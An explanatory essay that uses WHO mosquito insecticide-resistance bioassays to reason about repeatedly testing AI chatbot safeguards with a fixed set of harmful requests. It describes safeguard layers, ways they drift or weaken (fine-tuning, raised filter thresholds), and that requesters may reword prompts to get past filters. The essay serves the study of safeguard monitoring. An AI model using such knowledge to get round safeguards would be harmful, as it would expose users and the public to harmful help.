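# Testing AI Safeguards over Time with a Fixed Set of Harmful Requests: Lessons from Insecticide Resistance Tests

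## How mosquitoes are tested for resistance, and what AI safeguards do

Companies build safeguards into the AI systems they offer to the public, such as chatbots. A safeguard is any measure that stops an AI system from helping with harmful requests, such as training the system to refuse, filtering what users send or what the system answers, or restricting certain accounts. The systems change often after release, so a safeguard that worked in March may be weaker by September. One way to detect such a change is to send the system the same collection of harmful requests, called a fixed set, at intervals and compare how many the safeguards block each time.

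Public health has had a roughly similar routine for much longer. Since the early 1960s, the World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended a standard test of whether the mosquitoes in a given place still die when they touch a given insecticide. Testers expose mosquitoes to one fixed concentration, count the dead, compare the count with set thresholds, and repeat the test the next year. Nobody appears to have published an analysis of how far this routine could guide the testing of AI safeguards, so the comparison has to start with how the mosquito test and AI safeguards each work.

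### Insecticide resistance

Malaria control relies heavily on insecticides, mostly in treated bed nets and in sprays for the inside walls of houses. WHO's *Test procedures for insecticide resistance monitoring in malaria vector mosquitoes* (2016) defines resistance as the ability of mosquitoes to survive exposure to a standard dose. Resistance arises by natural selection, when a few mosquitoes happen to carry a protective mutation and survive to breed while the insecticide kills others. Some mutations speed up the enzymes that break the insecticide down. Others alter the protein that the insecticide attacks, so the insecticide no longer binds to it. A single mutation of the second kind can protect against both DDT and certain pyrethroids, the class of insecticide most common on bed nets, so a population can resist an insecticide it has never been exposed to. WHO's *World malaria report 2025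 partner briefing* (2025) reports confirmed pyrethroid resistance in 48 of the 53 countries that monitored it between 2020 and 2024.

### One test, from tube to verdict

WHO's *Standard operating procedure for testing insecticide susceptibility of adult mosquitoes* (2022) comes in two versions, one for tubes and one for bottles. WHO prescribes tubes for insecticides that filter paper can hold. For compounds that are unstable on paper or will not soak into it, the tester coats the inside of a glass bottle instead. In both versions, the tester exposes the mosquitoes for one hour and, for most insecticides, counts the deaths 24 hours later.

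In the 2016 procedures for the tube test, the tester takes 120 to 150 female mosquitoes, three to five days old, that have not fed on blood, and gently sucks them into six holding tubes, 20 to 25 to a tube. After an hour, the tester removes any that have died or cannot fly, since handling alone may have injured them. A sliding gate then joins each holding tube to a second tube. Four of the second tubes are lined with paper treated with insecticide. The other two are lined with paper that carries only oil, to show how many mosquitoes die without insecticide. The tester blows the mosquitoes through the gate, closes it, and leaves them for one hour. The tester then returns them to the holding tubes, gives them a pad of cotton wool soaked in sugar water, and keeps them warm and humid for 24 hours before counting the dead. Mosquitoes that still move but cannot stand, or cannot fly in a coordinated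 way, are counted as dead.

The test exposes about 100 mosquitoes in total to the insecticide, and the result is their mortality, the percentage that died. The paper carries the insecticide at what WHO calls the discriminating concentration, which WHO works out beforehand on mosquitoes known to be susceptible. Over a fixed exposure time, this concentration kills nearly all susceptible mosquitoes, so the tester can count any survivor as resistant.

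WHO then sorts the population into one of three classes. Mortality of 98% or more means the population is susceptible. Mortality under 90% confirms resistance without a repeat test. Mortality from 90% to just under 98% means possible resistance, and the tester has to repeat the test on a new sample from the same population. If mortality in the second test is also under 98%, resistance is confirmed. The new sample should not be the offspring of mosquitoes from the first test, presumably because they would descend from the survivors.

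A population that scores 97% twice gets the same label as one that scores 40% once. The label indicates that resistance is present but not how strong it is, which is why WHO later added tests at five and ten times the standard concentration. The label also does not establish that nets or sprays have stopped working in people's houses. WHO warned in 2016 that confirmed resistance may not correlate with failure in the field.

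WHO has stricter rules for chlorfenapyr, a newer insecticide, because its test results vary so much with conditions, especially temperature. It asks for at least three tests before anyone declares resistance. In every test, mortality after 72 hours must be below 90%, while mortality in a susceptible laboratory colony tested alongside must be at least 98%.

### Why age and crowding matter

Evidence supports the rules on age and group size. In *Reviewing the WHO Tube Bioassay Methodology*, Praulins, McDermott and colleagues (2022) exposed a susceptible laboratory strain to a concentration of permethrin, a pyrethroid, that should kill about half the mosquitoes. About half died in well-filled tubes, but only 7% died in tubes of ten, and that figure rose only to 15% after an extra round of testing. The researchers guess that mosquitoes in a sparse tube can rest on the untreated ends without being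 disturbed by others. Age also affected mortality, with mosquitoes six to nine days old dying more readily than those two to five days old.

The half-lethal concentration made these effects easy to see, because at the full discriminating concentration most of a susceptible strain would have died however the tester arranged the tubes. When the team tested a resistant strain at the full concentration, crowding no longer had an effect by the 24-hour count, but age still did. The effect of age is more worrying, because a tester who uses older mosquitoes will underestimate resistance in the populations that have it.

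Laboratories can also report very different results for what is nominally the same strain. In the publications that Praulins and colleagues reviewed, mortality for one resistant strain after a one-hour exposure to the same concentration of permethrin ranged from 3.4% to 78%. They suspect that colonies with the same name have become different in different laboratories. Such disagreement is seldom noticed because, according to Praulins and Gleave (2023) in *I2I Landscaping exercise*, when two studies share a strain it is usually a susceptible one, and susceptible strains show 100% mortality in this test everywhere. Agreement at 100% is very little evidence that two laboratories would agree when mortality is lower.

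### Where the mosquitoes come from

A hundred mosquitoes have to represent a whole local population, so a large part of the 2016 edition covers how to catch them. It excludes males, which are smaller and frailer and die more often even without insecticide. It lists three sources of females, in order of preference for getting a sample of uniform age.

The first source is larvae, collected from the water where they breed and raised to adults. The tester should draw on several breeding sites, because larvae from one puddle may be siblings from a single batch of eggs, and a hundred siblings provide far less information than a hundred unrelated insects. The type of site also matters, because pesticide residues and mosquito species differ between a rice field and a rainwater pool. The second source is the offspring of wild females, raised from at least 30 batches of eggs for the same reason. The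 third is wild females, tested directly. This takes the least equipment, and these are the insects that bite people, but nobody knows their age, and some may already have survived exposure to insecticide. WHO expects this to make results more variable and probably to understate resistance.

So the tester has to choose between a sample that can be compared from year to year and one that resembles the mosquitoes in people's bedrooms. WHO leans towards comparability but does not forbid the alternative.

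After the test, the tester checks the mosquitoes' species. *Anopheles gambiae*, the best-known African malaria mosquito, belongs to a group of eight species that look alike. Not all of them carry malaria, and they may differ in resistance. If the tester pools them, a change in the mix of species can look like a change in resistance.

### Why testers go back to the same place

WHO recommended in 2016 that countries test for resistance at least once a year, or in step with the seasons or the farming calendar, because the frequency of resistance, its mechanisms and the mix of species in a single locality all vary markedly over time. A result from three years ago may therefore no longer describe the local mosquitoes. Where farmers spray the same chemicals that the health service uses, the spraying adds to the selection for resistance, and WHO suggests more intensive monitoring there.

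Testers also return to the same sites, so that they can distinguish a change in resistance from a difference between places. Suppose mortality is 99% in one village this year and 88% in another village next year. Resistance may have risen, or the second village may have had it all along. To find out which, testers have to return to the first village. Countries therefore test repeatedly at a network of sentinel sites, chosen to cover the range of mosquito species, landscapes and levels of malaria transmission. For the same reason, WHO, which has run a global database of these results since 2014, advises basing decisions on the most recent data from the smallest available area rather than on annual national figures.

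### Sixty years of small changes

The test kit dates from 1958, when resistance to DDT and its chemical relatives was already widespread. Praulins and colleagues recount that testers first exposed mosquitoes to four concentrations, chosen to span the range from no deaths to total mortality, which gave them a mortality curve. In 1970 the four became two, and in 1976 a WHO meeting settled on the single discriminating concentration. The number was reduced because the list of insecticides to monitor kept growing and nobody could run a full curve for each. A single concentration could not show how strong the resistance was, and WHO restored some of that information only in 2016, with the tests at higher concentrations.

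The other revisions look minor. In 1998 WHO added pyrethroids after a multi-laboratory study, and set a minimum of 100 mosquitoes per concentration. The recommended mosquito age rose from one to three days in 1998 to two to five days in 2006 and three to five days in 2013. The prescribed temperature also changed, and the 2016 edition is slightly inconsistent, giving 25 °C in its passage on test conditions and 27 °C in its instructions for the holding period.

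These changes to the test procedures matter mainly because researchers did not all adopt them at the same time. Of the 61 publications that Praulins and colleagues examined, over half followed procedures that were between 3 and 18 years out of date, and 44% used mosquitoes of the wrong age for the edition they cited. Anyone who combines such results into a trend line risks mistaking a change in method for a change in the mosquitoes.

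In 2022 WHO replaced the 2016 procedures with its *Manual for monitoring insecticide resistance in mosquito vectors and selecting appropriate interventions*. The manual also replaced the separate instructions for monitoring resistance in *Aedes* mosquitoes, which spread dengue and Zika, according to MESA's *Updated WHO guidance for monitoring resistance in mosquito vectors* (2022). It still seems to be the current edition, since WHO's *Updates for insecticide resistance monitoring* (June 2026) gives discriminating concentrations for two new insecticides and leaves their inclusion to a future update of the manual.

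### What stands between a harmful request and a harmful answer

A chatbot is built on a language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with making a poison, for example, usually has to get past several safeguards, which work in quite different ways.

The first safeguard may apply before the user has typed anything. A company can block unverified accounts from certain functions, limit how many requests an account may send, or ban accounts with a history of abuse. The next safeguard is an input filter, often a smaller model used only to score each request for signs of harm. If the score passes a threshold, the system returns a stock message and the main model never receives the request.

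If a request passes the filter, the model receives it along with standing instructions from the company, which users normally can't see and which may list topics to avoid. The model may then refuse the request because, after its initial training on text, developers trained it further on examples of harmful requests and suitable replies, and rewarded it for declining. This training makes refusal more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and its effect varies with the topic, wording and language of the request. Finally, an output filter may check the answer as the model writes it and cut it off partway.

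Companies also review conversations afterwards, automatically or by hand, and suspend accounts based on what they find. This can prevent further harmful answers, but it can't undo those already given.

Some ways of accessing a model don't include all of these safeguards. The same model may have every filter switched on in a consumer app, but fewer filters, or filters the customer can adjust, in a programming interface for business customers. A test result therefore applies to a specific combination of model, safeguards, access route and account type, which the model's name alone does not identify.

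An outside tester can't see most of this. The tester sends a request and gets back a refusal, a harmless general answer, an error message, or help. The natural summary is the block rate, the share of harmful requests that yield no harmful help, which combines blocks by every layer. An input filter can block all 100 requests in a set even if the model behind it would have answered 30 of them. The mosquito test has a similar limit, as WHO concedes that it gives little information about the mechanism behind any resistance it finds.

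### How a safeguard changes without notice

Drift is a change over time in how a deployed system responds to the same requests. It has several causes, and most begin with a decision that had little to do with those requests.

The most obvious cause is that companies regularly replace the model behind a product without changing the name. A product name, or an API label such as "latest", can refer to one model one day and its successor the next. The successor has had its own refusal training, with different examples and perhaps a different standard for what to refuse, so it may be stricter about weapons and laxer about fraud.

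Fine-tuning is harder to spot. It means training an existing model further on a smaller body of material, for instance to make it friendlier or better at legal work. This training adjusts the same internal numbers that hold the tendency to refuse, and it can weaken that tendency even when the new material contains nothing harmful. A business customer that fine-tunes a model for its own use may therefore weaken the model's safeguards without intending to.

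A company can change its filters without changing the model. Suppose an input filter scores requests from 0 to 1 and blocks everything above 0.5. Users complain that it blocks harmless questions about medicines, a problem called over-refusal, so the company raises the threshold to 0.7. Harmful requests that score between 0.5 and 0.7 now reach the model, which may or may not refuse them. A public list of model versions would not show this change. A company might also retrain the filter, extend it to new subjects, or switch it off for an hour during a fault.

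A model's refusals can also change with its settings, such as its standing instructions, its access to web search, and how long it reasons before it answers. Some services send easy requests to a cheaper model and hard ones to a stronger model, so changing how they divide requests changes which model's refusals the user sees. Account rules differ by country and subscription, so two testers may get different results at the same time.

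Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same request can get a refusal once and a partial answer the next time, even if the system has not changed. A single changed answer is therefore weak evidence of drift.

Resistance in mosquitoes spreads over generations because the insecticide kills the insects that lack it, so continued spraying favours more resistance. An AI system's safeguards, by contrast, can become stronger or weaker overnight because somebody edited a line of instructions, and they can change back before the next round of testing. Yearly testing suits mosquitoes in a village, but it would probably miss many of the changes in an AI system.

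The company sometimes announces a change, but often it announces the new model without mentioning the new threshold, so an outside tester has only the system's answers as evidence. What can that tester learn by repeatedly sending the same harmful requests?

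## What is held fixed and what is sampled afresh

The tester can learn whether the safeguards still treat those requests as they did before, but not whether they block the requests people are sending now. WHO's mosquito test has almost the opposite strength. Explaining why requires matching the parts of the AI test to the parts of the mosquito test, and there are two sensible ways to do that.

### Two ways to match the parts

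One way to match the two tests is to treat the safeguard as the insecticide and the requests as the mosquitoes. A blocked request then corresponds to a dead mosquito, a request that yields harmful help to a survivor, and the block rate to the mortality. This matching preserves the purpose of both tests, because health services want insecticide to kill mosquitoes, companies want safeguards to block harmful requests, and a falling percentage is bad news for either. It also preserves the arithmetic, since each test counts outcomes over about a hundred separate items.

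The analogy fails in other ways. A safeguard has no concentration that a tester could raise to five or ten times the standard. Requests don't breed, although people who find one that works may copy and vary it. A tester can also send the same request again next month, but can't retest a mosquito that died.

The alternative is to treat the fixed set of requests as the dose and the deployed systems as the insects. In each round, the tester gives the same requests to whatever system the company is running, much as WHO's testers apply the same concentration of insecticide to whatever mosquitoes live in the village. The fixed and changing parts of the two tests then match exactly. The growth of resistance also has a counterpart if the company trains each new version on requests that got past earlier ones.

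In this matching, a system that refuses corresponds to an insect that survives the dose, so resistance is desirable and the tester would have to read WHO's thresholds in reverse. A bigger problem is that there is hardly any population to sample. WHO asks for about 100 mosquitoes because individuals differ, whereas a company usually runs one system in a handful of configurations. Testing that system through a hundred accounts would capture even less variation than testing a hundred siblings from one batch of eggs. The tester's percentage is a share of the requests, which correspond to the dose, and the mosquito test has no equivalent measure.

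Treating requests as insects therefore works better, because the percentages then mean the same kind of thing. But the two tests detect different changes, because each can detect a change only in what it samples afresh. WHO keeps the insecticide fixed and samples new insects each year. If mortality falls from 99% to 85%, the mosquitoes have probably changed, because the paper carried the same concentration of insecticide both times. The AI test keeps the requests fixed and samples the current safeguards. The same fall in the block rate would probably mean that the safeguards had changed, because the requests were the same word for word.

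A tester who repeats a fixed set of requests is therefore using the same design as a test malaria researchers use on bed nets, and is not really running WHO's resistance test.

### The cone test

A bed net loses insecticide through washing and wear, so researchers need to test whether a net that has hung over a bed for two years still kills mosquitoes. WHO's *Bioassay methods for insecticide-treated nets* (2024) gives the procedure. The tester fixes a square of netting, 25 or 30 cm across, to a sloping frame and attaches plastic cones, each 11 cm wide and 6 cm high, to the netting. The tester puts five female mosquitoes into each cone through a hole, leaves them close to the netting for three minutes, and takes them out. After an hour the tester counts how many cannot stand or fly properly, and after 24 hours how many are dead. As in the tube test, the tester also uses a cone over untreated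 netting for comparison.

The mosquitoes usually come from a laboratory colony, and tests of nets treated only with pyrethroids usually use a susceptible strain. *Interceptor® long-lasting insecticidal net* reports a three-year trial in which researchers collected 30 nets at the start and again every six months, and exposed 80 mosquitoes of one susceptible strain to each net. Praulins and Gleave note that researchers can detect changes in nets' killing power by comparing nets collected at different times.

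The method revealed a serious failure in Papua New Guinea. While the country was distributing nets of a single brand, PermaNet 2.0, average malaria prevalence fell from 16% in 2008 to 1% in 2014. It then rose again. In *Decreased bioefficacy of long-lasting insecticidal nets and the resurgence of malaria*, Vinit, Timinao and colleagues (2020) tested nets from unopened packaging on a susceptible colony of a local mosquito species. All 25 nets made between 2007 and 2012 met the standard of the time, which was 80% of mosquitoes dead after 24 hours or 95% knocked down after one hour. Only 17% of the 167 nets made between 2013 and 2019 met it. Regular monitoring had found no pyrethroid resistance in the country's malaria mosquitoes, so the resistance test had not revealed the problem. Vinit and colleagues think the weak nets contributed to the return of malaria, probably alongside other causes.

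Bubun, Anetul and colleagues (2022), in *Coating formulation change leads to inferior performance of long-lasting insecticidal nets*, traced the drop to the coating that holds the insecticide on the fibres. The coating contained a fluorocarbon polymer up to 2012, but not in later nets. The product name stayed the same, and the amount of insecticide stayed roughly the same. Inspectors measured that amount before delivery, and the nets kept passing. This is very similar to a company changing a filter's threshold without changing the product's name. Bubun and colleagues also point out that resistant wild mosquitoes can mask such a fault, presumably because many of them survive a good net too. That is a strong argument for testing with a fixed susceptible strain, and it applies equally to a fixed set of requests.

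Results from Cameroon illustrate the weakness of the design. *Reduced performance of community bednets against pyrethroid-resistant Anopheles funestus and Anopheles gambiae* (Ngongang-Yipmo, Tchouakui and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of new nets bought in the capital and used nets collected from a nearby village. New PermaNet 2.0 nets killed 78.6% of a susceptible laboratory strain, and used ones killed 70%. Both new and used nets killed only about 1% of the wild *Anopheles funestus* from the village. The researchers had tried only the better-performing nets on wild mosquitoes, so poor nets do not explain the result. A tester with only the laboratory strain would have correctly concluded that the used nets were nearly as good as new, but would have missed that both killed almost none of the village's wild *Anopheles funestus*.

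The cone test can indicate that a net's surface carries enough active insecticide to affect mosquitoes in a laboratory, but WHO does not consider it an effective way to assess how well the net would perform in use. By the same reasoning, a block rate of 99% on a fixed set indicates that the safeguards are switched on and still work against familiar requests.

### Keeping the strain the same

The cone test also depends on the laboratory strain staying the same. Kisumu, a susceptible strain from Kenya, has been kept in laboratories since 1953. *Multi-centre discriminating concentration determination of broflanilide and potential for cross-resistance* reports that two Tanzanian laboratories check their Kisumu colonies about every three months by exposing mosquitoes to insecticides and by looking for known resistance mutations.

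*Characterisation of Anopheles strains used for laboratory screening* (Williams, Flood and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar routine at the Liverpool School of Tropical Medicine. Staff there expose every strain to six insecticides once a year and examine the genes of 48 females about every fifth generation. Before a test they weigh 20 females and use the batch only if the weight is close to the colony's average. Resistance can fade when nothing selects for it, so staff regularly expose the resistant strains to a pyrethroid. This has kept the strains resistant to pyrethroids, but they have lost some of their resistance to other classes.

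Checks sometimes show that a supposedly susceptible colony has become resistant. In *Significant variations in tolerance to clothianidin and pirimiphos-methyl*, Oruni, Arinaitwe and colleagues (2025) report that their Kisumu colony in Uganda resisted two pyrethroids and DDT, probably because wild mosquitoes had got in. Anyone who had tested pyrethroid nets on that colony without checking it would have wrongly blamed the nets when mosquitoes survived.

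Test results can differ between two mosquito strains even when both are properly susceptible. Mbwambo, Bubun and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of cone bioassay estimates at two laboratories with different Anopheles mosquitoes*, tested 20 unused nets in Tanzania and in Papua New Guinea, using a different susceptible species in each place. Thirteen nets passed in Tanzania and eight in Papua New Guinea. Similarly, two fixed sets of requests could give different results for the same chatbot, even if both sets are plainly harmful.

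*Strain Characterisation for Measuring Bioefficacy of ITNs Treated with Two Active Ingredients* (Lees, Armistead and colleagues, 2022) reports how a group of specialists decided to keep such tests comparable over several years. They rejected sending one standard strain to every laboratory, partly because separated colonies diverge and partly because a resistant strain might escape. Instead, they recommended that each laboratory measure its own strain's resistance before and after a round of tests, include a brand-new net as a control, and store some of the nets from each round so that testers can compare old and new nets side by side at the end. Wild mosquitoes were only a fallback for this purpose, because they vary too much from one collection to the next.

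A fixed set of requests is much easier to maintain, because it is a text file and a tester can confirm in a second that no character has changed. The old safeguard is harder to keep. Bubun and colleagues still had nets from 2012 and used them as a control in their cone tests, but few outside testers of chatbots could run an old safeguard as a control.

### Crossing two versions with two sets

Either side can change, so the natural remedy is to vary both. WHO has moved toward this for nets. Its *Guidance for the interpretation of bioassay results without reference to pre-selected thresholds* (2023) explains that WHO no longer relies solely on tests with susceptible strains, partly because resistance has spread, and that testers need strains whose resistance suits the product. *Multi-country evaluation of the durability of pyrethroid plus piperonyl-butoxide insecticide-treated nets* describes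 a plan to expose a susceptible and a resistant strain to the same nets.

Ismail, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal platform for ITN efficacy*, took two versions of PermaNet 2.0, from 2012 and 2019, and tested each against several mosquito strains. The older net killed 100% of the Kisumu mosquitoes and the newer one 96%, a difference that could easily be chance. The older net killed 56% of a partly resistant strain from Busia in Uganda, while the newer one killed only 11%. Kisumu mosquitoes died so easily that even the weaker net killed nearly all of them. Two highly resistant West African strains were no more informative, because neither net killed more than 7% of them. The small difference on Kisumu fits poorly with the findings of Vinit and colleagues, whose susceptible mosquitoes clearly showed which nets were weaker. This mismatch is another reason not to rely on a single strain.

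The same crossing works for safeguards. The tester needs two versions of the system, the current one and a reference version preserved from an earlier date, and two sets of requests, the fixed set and a fresh set collected for this round. Sending both sets to both versions gives four block rates. The rates below are invented, and the sets are assumed to be large enough to rule out chance.

| | Fixed set | Fresh set |
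|---|---|---|
| Reference version | 99% | 88% |
| Current version | 99% | 94% |

Both versions score 99% on the fixed set. A tester who had only this set would report no change, which would be correct for those requests taken together. But a score of 99% leaves room for only one percentage point of improvement, so the fixed set is nearly as uninformative here as the Kisumu strain was for Ismail and colleagues.

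The reference version blocks 99% of the fixed set and 88% of the fresh set. The safeguards are the same in both cases, so the fresh requests must be harder to block. People may have learned to word their requests in ways that get through. Or the tester may have gathered the fresh set from different places, with more requests on difficult subjects, which could lower the block rate even if nothing outside the test had changed. To tell these explanations apart, the tester has to collect each fresh set by the same procedure that produced the fixed set.

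The block rate on the fresh set rises from 88% for the reference version to 94% for the current one. The leak rate, the share of harmful requests that yield harmful help, halves from 12% to 6%. So the company's changes helped against the newer requests, unless the current version blocks more of everything. The tester would also need to send harmless requests to rule that out.

The current version blocks 99% of the fixed set but 94% of the fresh one, so quoting the fixed-set figure as the present level of protection overstates it by five percentage points.

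Suppose another tester had followed WHO's practice literally and collected new requests each time, with no reference version. The fixed set was fresh when first collected, so this tester would have seen 99% in the earlier round and 94% in the later one, and would probably have reported that the safeguards were getting worse. In fact, harder requests lowered the figure by 11 points and better safeguards raised it by 6. (Counting in the other order gives no change on the old requests, then a loss of 5 points when the requests change. The total is the same, but the split differs because the improvement appears only on the fresh requests.) So one competent tester would report no change using the fixed set, and another would report a decline using new requests, even though the safeguards had improved.

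### The figure that is hardest to get

Three of the four figures are fairly easy to obtain. The tester already has the reference version's score on the fixed set and can run the current version on both sets. The fourth figure, the reference version's 88% on the fresh requests, is harder to get because nobody can measure it until those requests exist, and by then the company may have retired that version. In that case the tester has only 99%, 99% and 94%, and cannot tell whether the old safeguards would have done better or worse than 94% on the fresh requests.

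To preserve a version, the company would also have to keep all the filters and settings around the model. It may be reluctant, because an old version takes up computing capacity and may have weaknesses that the company doesn't want anyone to exploit. Outsiders can keep a copy of a model that anyone can download, but usually without the filters that a company runs around it.

The tester has two partial substitutes. When a company runs the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks, the tester can send that round's fresh set to both, and can link such comparisons from one changeover to the next. But errors accumulate along the chain, and each comparison uses different requests. The tester could also keep a downloaded model with a filter that never changes, and send it every fresh set. If its block rate kept falling, the requests would be getting harder to block, at least for that system.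 The model would serve as a control, like the brand-new net that Lees and colleagues recommend, but a weaker one, because a request that gets past one company's safeguards may not get past another's.

### RADE and its measure of drift

The closest published proposal is in *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for judging deployed language-model systems by the value they deliver after costs and failures. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing every update on a persistent set of requests and on a fresh set that reflects a shift in use. They write about assistants in general rather than harmful requests in particular, and they present the idea as a concept, without experiments.

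They also define a statistic for drift. Let g_t(x) be the type of outcome that version t chooses for request x, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. The drift between one version and the next is

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)],

the probability that a request, drawn at random from those the system receives, gets a different type of outcome from the new version. In practice the tester estimates D as the share of the persistent set whose outcome changed.

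D can show changes that the block rate misses. Suppose a fixed set has 1,000 requests and each of two versions leaks on ten of them. The block rate is 99% both times, but D is zero if the same ten leak and 2% if ten different ones do. When the only outcomes are "blocked" and "leaked" and both leak rates are small, D can lie anywhere from the difference between the two rates to their sum. A version that has become stricter about fraud and less strict about weapons can therefore have an unchanged block rate, but computing D identifies the requests whose outcomes changed.

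Abbas and colleagues state two limits of D. First, a change in outcome may be an improvement, so a D above zero is a reason to look at the requests rather than a failure. Second, D does not measure changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same. This second limit matters a great deal for harmful requests, because a vague answer and a detailed one could both count as answering.

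A version's outcome for a given request can vary from run to run, but the formula treats it as fixed. If a request leaks with probability p each time, two runs of the same version will have different outcomes for it with probability 2p(1 − p), which is one half when p is one half. D will then be above zero even if nothing has changed. A tester should first run one version twice to find out how often outcomes differ by chance.

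D has the practical advantage that a tester can still calculate it after the company has retired the old version, because all it needs from that version is the recorded outcomes on the persistent set. But Abbas and colleagues do not call for running the old version on the fresh set, so a tester who followed their protocol in the invented example would have the 99%, 99% and 94% but not the 88%.

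## Setting the dose and choosing the requests

A fixed set is only useful if the block rate falls when the safeguards get weaker. If the requests are so blatant that even a damaged safeguard blocks them, the block rate will stay the same every month. WHO faces a similar problem when it chooses the insecticide concentration for a resistance test. Too high a concentration kills resistant mosquitoes along with susceptible ones, and too low a concentration leaves susceptible mosquitoes alive. WHO has a procedure for finding a concentration in between, and part of it can also be used to choose requests.

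### From many concentrations to one

Testers begin with a mosquito colony they know to be susceptible to the insecticide. They expose separate batches to a series of concentrations, from one that kills almost no mosquitoes to one that kills them all, and plot mortality against the logarithm of the concentration. They use the logarithm because tolerance varies by multiples, so doubling the concentration from 1 to 2 units has roughly the same effect as doubling it from 10 to 20. The points usually form an S-shaped curve.

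The traditional way to fit that curve is the probit model. It assumes that each mosquito has its own lethal threshold, and that the logarithms of these thresholds follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The share killed at concentration x is then

P(x) = Φ(a + b log₁₀ x).

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. The number a sets the position of the curve and b sets its steepness, and the tester estimates both from the counts of dead mosquitoes. A colony of very similar mosquitoes has a large b, because a small increase in concentration takes it from nearly all alive to nearly all dead. Turning the formula round gives the concentration that kills a chosen share p:

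log₁₀ LC = (Φ⁻¹(p) − a) / b.

The term Φ⁻¹(p) is 0 for 50% mortality, 2.33 for 99% and 3.09 for 99.9%. In a hypothetical colony, the LC50 (the concentration that kills half) is 1 microgram per bottle, so a is 0, and the steepness b is 4. The LC99.9 is then 10^(3.09/4), or about 5.9 micrograms per bottle.

In its 2016 procedures, WHO sets the discriminating concentration at twice the LC99.9, or at twice the lowest concentration that consistently killed every mosquito. For the invented colony, twice the LC99.9 is 11.8 micrograms, and under the model only about one susceptible mosquito in 100,000 would survive it. Because the concentration is doubled, the test misses small rises in tolerance.

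The two rules can give different doses for the same insects. *Quantitative genetic analysis of diamide resistance in Australian Spodoptera litura (Fabricius)* describes how researchers chose a dose for a crop moth, using a colony that had lived in a laboratory for over 35 generations without insecticide. The most tolerant batch had an LC99.9 of 0.218 milligrams per litre of food, but no insect survived 0.12 milligrams per litre. The researchers doubled 0.12 to about 0.25 to avoid calling susceptible moths resistant, whereas doubling the LC99.9 would have given 0.44.

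Testers also have to extrapolate the LC99.9 from a curve based on lower concentrations, where some mosquitoes live and some die. They can hardly observe it directly, because on average only 0.3 of 300 mosquitoes exposed to that concentration would survive. A modest error in the curve's steepness therefore produces a large error in the LC99.9. If the invented colony's b were 3 instead of 4, its LC50 would still be 1, but its LC99.9 would rise from 5.9 to 10.7.

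### Two hundred thousand mosquitoes

By 2017 WHO had not validated a new discriminating concentration for *Anopheles* or *Aedes* mosquitoes since 1998, although several new insecticides had appeared. It therefore coordinated a study of 18 insecticides, which ran until 2021. *A new WHO bottle bioassay method to assess the susceptibility of mosquito vectors* (Corbel, Kont and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for the seven insecticides that had to be tested in bottles instead of on treated paper. Twenty-one laboratories took part and tested seven mosquito species between them.

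Six of the laboratories first worked out the details of the method, such as how long to dry the bottles and how long to wait before counting the dead insects. WHO accepted a protocol for an insecticide only when three independent laboratories got consistent results with it. Three other insecticides never met this requirement, and the researchers dropped them from the bottle test.

In the main experiments, each laboratory first tested a wide range of concentrations on 50 mosquitoes each to find the interval in which mortality rose from 0% to 100%. It then chose six concentrations within that interval and ran the full test three times, using a total of 300 mosquitoes per concentration. The study used 191,822 mosquitoes, and Corbel and colleagues believe it produced the largest set of mosquito toxicity data ever.

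They replaced the probit model with a five-parameter logistic function, a more flexible curve whose upper and lower parts can differ in shape. They fitted it with Bayesian methods, which give a range of plausible curves instead of a single best one.

Some laboratories agreed closely. For the insecticide clothianidin and the Asian malaria mosquito *Anopheles stephensi*, three Indian laboratories found LC50s of 0.63, 0.70 and 0.80 micrograms per bottle. But for prallethrin and the tiger mosquito *Aedes albopictus*, the LC50 was 0.78 in Brazil and 3.7 in Malaysia. The laboratories kept different colonies of that species, so some of the gap may come from the mosquitoes and some from the handling. Each laboratory ran too few repeats to separate the two.

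The top of the curve was much less certain than the middle. For chlorfenapyr and *Anopheles gambiae*, the LC50 estimates from individual tests ranged about tenfold, from 2.2 to 21 micrograms, while the LC99 estimates ranged from 37 to 18,000 micrograms. Corbel and colleagues found that the concentrations killing 80%, 90% or 95% were easier to estimate, yet WHO derives its discriminating concentrations from the LC99. An alternative is to multiply a lower point on the curve by a larger number. *Multi-centre discriminating concentration determination of broflanilide and potential for cross-resistance* gives both calculations for six colonies. Twice the LC99 ranged from 1.1 to 54 micrograms per millilitre, and three times the LC95 ranged from 0.74 to 17.8. The second range is about half as wide in relative terms, but still very wide.

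WHO used the bottle data to set 17 new discriminating concentrations. It then ran a smaller study in 2022 and 2023, in which five laboratories tested six insecticides on *Culex* mosquitoes, according to WHO's *Discriminating concentrations of insecticides for monitoring resistance in Culex quinquefasciatus and Culex tarsalis*. WHO's *Quality of conduct and interpretation of insecticide susceptibility in bioassays* (2025) reports that a meeting in September 2024 settled the requirements for deriving discriminating concentrations and that a protocol would follow.

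### Two answers for broflanilide

Setting a test concentration takes a lot of judgement, as it did for broflanilide, a new insecticide for spraying walls. Health services began using it before WHO had set a concentration. Ando, Mori and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for or advise the manufacturer, Mitsui, proposed a temporary one in *Determination of the preliminary discriminating concentration of broflanilide against malaria vector mosquito Anopheles gambiae*. They gathered results from nine research facilities, all of which had tested colonies of the same susceptible strain, Kisumu.

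WHO advises that a usable set of results should include at least two concentrations that kill less than half the mosquitoes, one that kills about half, two that kill more than half and one that kills about all. The fitted curve should also pass a statistical test of how well it matches the data. None of the nine sets met every condition, mainly because eight of them came from trials with other purposes. In Zambia and Uganda every concentration killed every mosquito, so there was no curve to fit. In Liverpool no concentration killed more than about 90%. At one Tanzanian facility the curve fit so poorly that it put the LC99 at 27.84 micrograms per bottle, although every mosquito had died at 2.15.

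Two sets remained, from Burkina Faso and from another Tanzanian facility. Their LC99s were 8.42 and 0.57, a fifteenfold difference for what was nominally one strain. Following WHO's guidance, the researchers doubled the higher figure to get 16.84. They considered rounding to 17 but proposed 18, because 17 was awkward for preparing dilutions and several countries were already testing at 18.

Three months later WHO published concentrations, in micrograms per bottle, from its own multi-centre study of broflanilide and a second new insecticide, isocycloseram.

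| Mosquito | Broflanilide | Isocycloseram |
|---|---|---|
| *Anopheles gambiae* | 10 | 30 |
| *Anopheles funestus* | 15 | 60 |
| *Anopheles stephensi* | 25 | 50 |
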